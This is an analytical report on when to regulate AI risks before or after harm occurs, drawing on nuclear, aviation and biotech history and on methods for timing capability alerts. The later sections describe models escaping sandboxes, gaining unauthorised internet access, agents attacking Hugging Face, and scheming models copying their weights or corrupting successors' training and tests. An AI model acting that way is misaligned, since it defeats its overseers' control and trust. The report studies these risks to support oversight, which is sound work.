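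People who cannot get an approved treatment may use something else instead. Mulligan notes that before the FDA approved COVID-19 vaccines, many people used remedies outside the agency's control that might have been unsafe or useless. He found that the accelerated approval of those vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because it helped the wider economy recover.

### Nuclear power

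Nuclear engineers could not wait for many accidents to learn from, so they tried to calculate the risk. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) traced the chains of failures that could lead to a release of radiation. For each chain, the team estimated how often the first failure would occur and how likely each later one was, then multiplied the numbers. The study indicated that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than a sudden break in one of the largest pipes, which regulators had concentrated on.

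The study's summary, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described the risks to the public as "comparatively small". According to a University of Victoria summary, expert reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought it had greatly understated its margin of error. But they credited it with making the study of reactor safety more rational. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

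Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water leaked out, the operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with having identified key weaknesses behind the accident.

Its probabilities are harder to judge. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* gives the study's estimate for an accident of this kind as between one in 250 and one in 25,000 reactor-years. Over 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident was therefore 80% at the higher rate and under 2% at the lower. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent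 with the study's estimate, but so wide a range would also have been consistent with no accident. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites an industry research institute's view that the study may have understated its margin of error, though not necessarily by much.

Engineers also had a warning from an incident in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was running at low power, so little harm followed. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned that the same mistake at full power could be disastrous, but the company did not pass on new instructions before the accident in Pennsylvania. Advance analysis and an earlier incident had both revealed the weakness, but neither helped because no one told the operators in Pennsylvania.

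The radiation from Three Mile Island was expected to have health effects too small to measure. Some critics think the response to the accident did more harm than the radiation, because the United States stopped ordering reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead. Hansen and Tickner reply that electricity companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, largely for financial reasons.

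### Aviation

Aviation is the best example of learning from accidents. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them and resumed flights in March, although nobody had found the cause. In April a second Comet broke up. Engineers then put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as repeated flights would, until the metal cracked. Aircraft designers have allowed for this kind of metal fatigue ever since.

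Learning from accidents works in aviation because a crash is terrible but limited, and nobody can overlook it. Investigators can usually establish the cause from the wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Airlines also fly so often that rare faults show up. Many of the lessons now come from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA.

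Regulators must also approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. If that review misses a dangerous flaw, learning from a crash can be too slow to prevent another. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Regulators allowed the type to keep flying, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The same flight-control software contributed to both crashes.

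### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a human gut bacterium might acquire genes that cause cancer. No one had been hurt, but in July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed rules in 1976. Further research suggested that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories survived poorly outside them, and the agency began to relax the rules in 1978. By 1982 a company was selling human insulin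 made with the technique.

The precautions cost some laboratories money and delayed some research, including work on viruses that cause cancer. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, became a prominent critic of the rules. The feared epidemic never came, which supports his criticism in hindsight. But the pause came when scientists knew least about the risks, and the agency loosened the rules as scientists learned more, so if the precautions were a mistake, they did limited damage.

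AI companies would find this hard to copy. In 1974, relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same source of funding, and none had a product to sell.

### Warnings that people ignored or hid

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues examine three cases in which somebody knew about a danger well before governments dealt with it.

**Internet security.** A 1976 article described 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that the disorganised design of most operating systems made them very hard to secure. After Robert Morris's worm spread across the internet in 1988, a court sentenced him to probation, a fine and community service, but the weaknesses it exposed remained. By the time the internet became commercial, so many companies depended on its design that it was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate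 that poor security costs consumers 0.9–4.1% of US economic output a year, though nobody knows how much of that a safer early design would have prevented.

**Tobacco.** By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Cigarette packets did not have to carry a warning until 1966, and the companies lobbied successfully to keep it to one mild line. A 1998 legal settlement required them to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

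**Fossil fuels.** ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. A review for the British government later estimated that failing to act would cost 5–20% of economic output a year, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%.

Tobacco is an example of the reactive approach failing, because rules were supposed to follow observed harm and for years did not. Smokers were already dying, so the case is not really an argument for acting on speculative risks. The oil companies had useful predictions before most of the damage occurred. In both industries, the companies that knew most had a reason to hide what they knew, so Bommasani and colleagues want independent experts to check what AI developers report. They do not assume that AI companies have the same motives.

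### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains a longer list of neglected warnings. Its 14 case studies include radiation, which had injured people by 1896, and asbestos, which prompted a credible warning in 1898. Britain did not ban the last type until 1999.

In all 14 cases, people had a warning and failed to prevent the harm. Looking only at such cases makes warnings seem reliable. To estimate how often warnings are right, a researcher would also need the ones that came to nothing. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable.

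For a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples and found 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They accepted only the four in which a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had later become highly confident that the risk did not exist. The cases break down as follows.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
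| Science still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a plant disease that American officials expected to ruin the 1971 corn harvest, and swine flu. In 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths. The flu epidemic never came. The programme cost over $100 million, and the lawsuits probably cost about the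 same.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have worked much like an if-then commitment. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are far rarer than misses, but their method makes a false alarm hard to prove. If all 32 unsettled risks proved harmless, and regulators had acted on each, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. For example, they call the flavouring monosodium glutamate a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe.

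The 88 cases are also not a random sample, since most come from four works by other writers. They leave out the rules on recombinant DNA, which might have qualified as a fifth false alarm. They also could not include the drugs that Peltzman thought companies had failed to develop, because nobody raises an alarm about a drug that was never developed. The review is good evidence that many supposed false alarms involved real dangers, but weak evidence about how often precaution goes wrong.

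### When is waiting tolerable?

People could rely on learning from plane crashes because the harm was limited, visible, traceable and quick to stop. Smoking harmed people one at a time, but the harm took decades to appear and no doctor could prove which cigarette had caused it. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long after people stop emitting it. AI risks also vary in how far the harm spreads, how soon it appears, whether it can be traced and how quickly it can be stopped.

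| AI risk | Small? | Visible? | Reversible? | Attributable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant enters the wrong amount on an invoice | Yes | Yes, if someone checks | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring software discriminates | Not if many employers use it | Rarely to a single applicant | Partly; the employer can replace the software | Yes, with enough data |
| Users become dependent on a chatbot | Not if millions use it | Slowly | Uncertain | Difficult |
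| An agent attacks a hospital's computers | It depends on the hospital's defences | Usually, but perhaps late | Files often are, injuries may not be | Sometimes |
| A terrorist uses a model's advice to spread a virus | No | Only once people fall ill | No | Perhaps never |

Waiting for harm is reasonable for the invoice but indefensible for the virus. Discrimination in hiring is closer to the invoice, but only if someone compares the results for thousands of applicants, because a single rejection does not reveal it. Dependence on chatbots is more like tobacco. Companies may learn of it first from their own data, and millions of people may have the habit before the evidence convinces everyone.

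Small errors can also cause widespread harm when many organisations rely on the same system. A faulty model may misread invoices in 10,000 offices on the same morning, while a clerk who makes the same mistake affects only one.

But these features can change. Crashes became easier to explain after regulators made airlines install flight recorders, and pilots reported more of their mistakes once they could do so confidentially. An AI company can keep a record of what its agents do, so that investigators can trace a failure. This would make it safer to respond to some kinds of harm after they happen, though it would not help with harm that no one can undo.

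## How early can a model's risks be measured?

Assessors can estimate a model's risks before it is trained, but the earliest estimates are the least certain. How early a developer needs a warning depends on how fast the dangerous capability is growing and how long the safeguards take to build.

### Before training: risk models

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should do most of their risk work before the final training run, the long, expensive run that produces the model. Some safeguards, such as protections against theft of a model's weights, take a long time to build. A team that studies the risks well before release also faces less commercial pressure to compromise on safety to meet a deadline.

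The work starts with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. For example, a criminal group might use an AI model to find a flaw in a company's software, write an attack that exploits it, get into the network and install malware. Experts estimate the probability of each step and how much a more skilled AI model would raise it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analysed chains of failures in much the same way.

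The developer then sets three related levels:

- a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it will accept
- a threshold for a key risk indicator, usually a test score that signals a dangerous capability
- a threshold for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work.

A model's capability, its developer's security and the risk the developer will accept are linked, so any two determine the third. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The developer would then need a particular level of security to keep the annual chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If it could not reach that level, it would have to stop development until it could.

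After this preparation, the jobs left for developers during training and before release are measuring the risk indicators and letting experts attack the model without a fixed list of dangers. The open-ended attacks are necessary because a risk model covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. For instance, a team might assume that a model can help with a biological weapon only if it learned the relevant biology in training, and overlook that a user could supply the biology if the model can read very long documents.

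The weakest part of the method is the step from a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish, and the reactor engineers, who understood their machines much better, were criticised for overconfidence. But even if a risk model's probabilities are poor, a developer can use it to identify which tests to prepare and which safeguard will take longest, and can start on both before it has an AI model to test.

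### Forecasts from scaling trends

Developers can also forecast how well a planned model will perform. They train a series of small models, plot performance against computing power and extend the curve, known as a scaling law, to the size of the planned model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of its computing power.

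Predictions about particular skills are less reliable. On one reasoning test in the same report, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. A model may also gain a dangerous skill that its developer didn't plan for. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

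Other forecasts extend a trend over time. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
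3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours, or that it can do half of all two-hour jobs.

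Forecasts based on this trend have been too low. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Cotra had raised the figure implied by the long-term trend to allow for some acceleration. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

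A forecast like this is a poor reason to skip a test, because only testing the next model can show whether it follows the trend.

### Tests on checkpoints

Once training has begun, a developer can test checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. A checkpoint can look safer than the finished model, partly because it has difficulty following instructions.

Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, and its performance often improves noticeably then. A checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks this improvement. Post-training then teaches the model to work through problems at length and to use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Even after training ends, somebody may find a better way to prompt the model or write software that helps it keep track of a long task.

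Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and an agent with more tokens can try more approaches. AISI's February 2026 estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI gave some models up to 100 million. A determined criminal may be willing to pay for the larger amount, so a test with the lower limit can understate what the model would do for them.

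AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. This difference alone is weak evidence that the later checkpoint is more capable, since two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least that large in the later one's favour about 18% of the time. But the later checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

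To avoid underestimating a finished model, a developer can give a checkpoint some quick post-training, good tools and a generous budget before testing it. Campos and colleagues want testers to put in as much effort as a real attacker would, so that tests estimate the upper limit of what a model could do. Even then, a high score is more informative than a low one. If a checkpoint breaks into a test network, the finished model probably can too, but if the checkpoint fails, the developer needs to test again.

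### From a small test to wide use

Even a finished model may behave dangerously too rarely for any practical test to detect. If a company asks a model 1,000 questions and gets only safe answers, it can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate of dangerous answers is probably below three in 1,000. The model may answer billions of questions after release, so even a much lower rate could produce many dangerous answers.

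Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same 1,000 questions. They estimate each question's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that any one answer to it will show the dangerous behaviour, instead of recording only whether an answer was dangerous. They can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous text from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to write it.

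They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest questions, the share *S* with a score above ψ tends to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative.

The riskiest of *n* questions should be near the point where *S* = 1/*n*. Putting this into the equation gives

ψₙ ≈ −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Equivalently, −ln *p* for the riskiest question is proportional to *n*^(1/*a*) and falls as *n* grows. The developer fits the line to the riskiest questions in a small test and extends it to the number of questions it expects after release.

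A small test can miss a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 1,000 test questions has a one in 8,000 chance of producing instructions for a chemical weapon, and that *a* = −4. If the company asked that question only once, the test would almost certainly find no problem. But the riskiest of 100,000 questions would have about a one in 17 chance of producing such instructions, and the riskiest of a million about one in five.

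To check the method, Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small sets of questions and compared them with results from sets up to 1,000 times larger. The behaviours they tested included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would gain power for the AI. For the risk of the worst question about dangerous information, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misaligned actions, the average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

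An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can distinguish a danger of one in a million from one in a thousand, but it can't certify that a model meets an exact limit. The method also assumes that later questions resemble the test questions. Attackers search for questions that work and share them, so they may find the worst ones much sooner than the formula predicts. The method is therefore better suited to ordinary large-scale use than to organised attacks.

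### When to test

Developers cannot run every test every day, so they need rules for when to test. METR says estimating one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check whether the agent cheated.

**Computing power** is one possible trigger for testing. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model reached that point just after one test, its effective compute would be four times greater by the next, only a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. With effective compute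 growing tenfold a year, closing that gap would have taken about two months.

A developer can easily measure computing power and knows it in advance, but a model can improve without much more of it. Anthropic has since abandoned the fourfold rule. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise policymakers to be ready to change the threshold's value and to replace computing power with a different measure.

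Testing by **calendar time** can catch improvements that testing by computing power misses, such as better tools for an existing model. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore also required tests every three months, and the company extended the interval to six months in 2024. A fixed interval is simple to check, but more progress happens between tests in a fast year than in a slow one.

**An alert threshold** is a test result set below the dangerous level to give the developer time to prepare. Google's safety framework defines a critical level of cyber capability at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level, and that a new version might reach it within months. Google began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards.

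That November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had still not reached the critical level. The alert had warned only that the level might be near, and Google had not withheld the model, so this was not a false alarm in the usual sense. The alert gave Google several months to prepare and mainly took up staff time.

### How much warning does an alert give?

Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months, and that the alert threshold is at 1/*k* of the dangerous level. To get from the alert to the danger, the capability must double log₂ *k* times. The warning time is therefore

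*T* = *d* × log₂ *k*.

At worst, a model passes the alert threshold the day after a test and nobody finds out until the next one. The warning time must therefore cover the full interval between tests plus the time needed to build safeguards. A developer that tests every three months and needs five months to build safeguards needs eight months' warning. In that time, a capability that doubles every four months grows 4-fold and one that doubles every two months grows 16-fold, so *k* must be at least 4 or 16 respectively.

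Halving the doubling time therefore squares the margin. The table gives the smallest *k* that provides enough warning.

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months, safeguards take 5 | Test every month, safeguards take 5 | Test every 3 months, safeguards take 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4.7 months | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 months | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 month | 256 | 64 | 16 |

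In this example, having most of the safeguards ready beforehand helps more than testing every month. That supports Campos and colleagues' case for early preparation, because the months a developer saves on safeguards matter most when progress is fast.

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of *d*. When AISI cut its estimate of *d* for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, a developer that had relied on the old figure and set *k* at 2 would have found that it had 4.7 months' warning instead of eight. After waiting three months for the next test, it would have had less than two months to do five months' work.

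Setting *k* very high has a drawback too. If a developer chooses 16 because it fears a doubling time of two months, and the true figure is four months, the alert comes 16 months before the danger, and if progress stalls, the danger never comes. An early alert justifies preparing safeguards and testing more often, but usually not restricting a model.

### Does the trend still hold?

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in METR's fit for models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. If the dangerous capability grew at the same rate, eight months' warning would require *k*, the ratio of the dangerous level to the alert level, to be about 3.7, or between 2.9 and 5.1 across that interval. An alert at a quarter of the dangerous level would therefore be about right.

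In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when a task required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

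The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons were less certain, since a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error largely cancels out if a developer sets both the alert and the dangerous level from the same test scores. But if the developer defines the dangerous level in hours of real human work, an error of that size could shorten its warning by almost five months at a doubling time of four months.

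Models also find it harder to progress by the same multiple of task length at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both steps have a *k* of 10, but a model could complete the first much faster, so an alert in that range would give less warning than the formula implies.

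Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had already warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, which would be over 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. A developer that needs eight months' warning cannot get it from a measurement that uncertain, so it needs harder tasks before its models have mastered the old ones.

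### Faster progress at Anthropic

The trend may also be speeding up. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

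METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

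If progress becomes *r* times as fast, the doubling time becomes *d*/*r*, and the necessary margin rises from *k* to *k*^*r*. Take a developer that needed *k* = 4 before the acceleration. If its dangerous capabilities sped up as much as the index did, it would now need:

| Speed-up | Basis | Necessary *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest estimate among METR's alternative analyses | 4.6 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 7.0 |
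| 1.9 | METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 14 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 49 |

A modest disagreement about the speed-up leads to a large one about the threshold. Outsiders can do little to settle it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's threshold for how much AI speeds up its research was hard to apply. In August the company said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic called it plausible in a private version of the report that the true figure was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. With this much uncertainty, the difference between an estimate just below two and one just above it means very little. METR's *Review of the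 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

A developer could avoid such arguments by acting when the top of the uncertainty range reaches the threshold, instead of when the best estimate does. That would produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if an alert leads only to preparation.

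Some critics think the trends exaggerate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google, and the gap was growing. If a danger depends on this kind of messy work, an alert based on METR's tasks could come years too early.

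This objection is stronger for automated research than for hacking. A research project can fail without anyone noticing for months, whereas an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Models improve fastest at tasks whose success a computer can check, and these include much of hacking. So Naam's figures are a good reason to be cautious about forecasts of automated research, but not to expect cyber capabilities to arrive late.

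### When a capability jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but developers finish models one at a time, and one can be much better than the last. If a new model is *J* times as capable as its predecessor, and the predecessor was just below the alert threshold, the remaining warning time is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*k*/*J*).

With *k* = 4, a fourfold jump removes all warning, however often the developer tests finished models. To keep eight months' warning despite such a jump, the developer would need *k* = 16 if the doubling time is four months, or *k* = 64 if it is two months. Testing checkpoints can help by dividing a large jump into smaller ones, if the checkpoints show the skill.

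The AI Security Institute's latest results look like a jump in capability. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

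Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had again switched off the cyber safeguards, but it did the same for Sol, so their absence does not explain the difference between the models.

Part of the jump comes from how AISI scores the test. A model that completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack fails, just like one that completes none. If each step succeeds independently and the model gets one try at each, a 90% success rate per step gives only a 3% chance of completing all 32. At 98% per step, the chance is 52%. A fairly small improvement in skill can therefore greatly increase how often a model passes.

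Scores that give credit for partial success rise more gradually. Irregular found that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. AISI also counts the steps a model completes on The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 out of 32, and the first model to finish the attack, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, averaged 22. Counting only completed attacks would have missed the warning in Opus 4.6's 16 steps. A developer should base its alert threshold on a partial score and treat completed attacks as a sign that the danger is already present.

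Partial scores help only while a test is still hard enough. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models beat it on the first try, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In five months, capabilities grow by a factor of 2.4 if they double every four months, and by a factor of 5.7 if they double every two. Evaluators therefore need to design each test for the models that will exist when the test is finished, and start on the next one before any model has passed.

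A developer that gets an alert too late can gain time by delaying the model's release. If it needs eight months' warning and gets four, it can delay the release by another four. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had already reached the Critical level, so this alert came at the dangerous level instead of well below it. OpenAI delayed the release, tested its safeguards more heavily and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Astra came out less than four weeks after the announcement. If the safeguards had needed five months, OpenAI would have had to choose between a much longer delay and releasing Astra without them.

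## Is a check before public release too late?

Delaying a release gives a developer time to prepare for what customers might do with the model, but it doesn't address harm that starts inside the company, where the model already exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developers and outside evaluators focused too much on tests shortly before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on its developer's computers, so METR compares it to a dangerous virus, which needs strong security long before anyone uses it. METR still wants tests before release, but considers them insufficient on their own.

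Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave the model to a few cybersecurity partners and had no plans to sell it generally, so a check tied to general release might never have happened.

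### How a model can do harm inside the company

Someone could steal a model before its public release. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and employees by withdrawing their access, but a thief can copy the weights for as long as they exist. Security therefore has to be ready by the time training produces a model worth stealing. Delaney and colleagues think, though, that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and perhaps harder.

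An employee could also misuse the model before it is tested for public release, for example to plan a cyberattack for a foreign government, and the test would come too late to prevent this. Some employees can use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have good reasons to keep such versions. For example, Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology.

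Agents inside a company may have access to code, training infrastructure and security controls that no customer can reach. An agent with aims its developers did not intend could use that access to copy its own weights to an outside computer or interfere with safety tests. In January 2025 METR described this as a possibility. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

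Finally, a company can use the model to build its successor. A model that writes training code, produces training examples or grades another model's answers has some influence over the next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could alter the training data so that its successor shares those goals, and the successor could do the same to the model after it. If the first model had also corrupted the tests, a check before release might find nothing wrong.

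This is the most speculative of the dangers, since the model would have to have such goals, hide them and get its changes past human reviewers, and the changes would then have to survive training. Stix and colleagues also describe a political danger that doesn't require any misbehaviour by the model. A company that automated its own research could get far ahead of its rivals and governments without anyone outside noticing.

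### OpenAI's pause

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. After a research model gained limited, unauthorised internet access in September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

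During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper recommends requiring developers to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, like those used in aviation. OpenAI conceded that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

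The company set out its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

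The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so a fast halt is little help if nobody notices the problem for a day.

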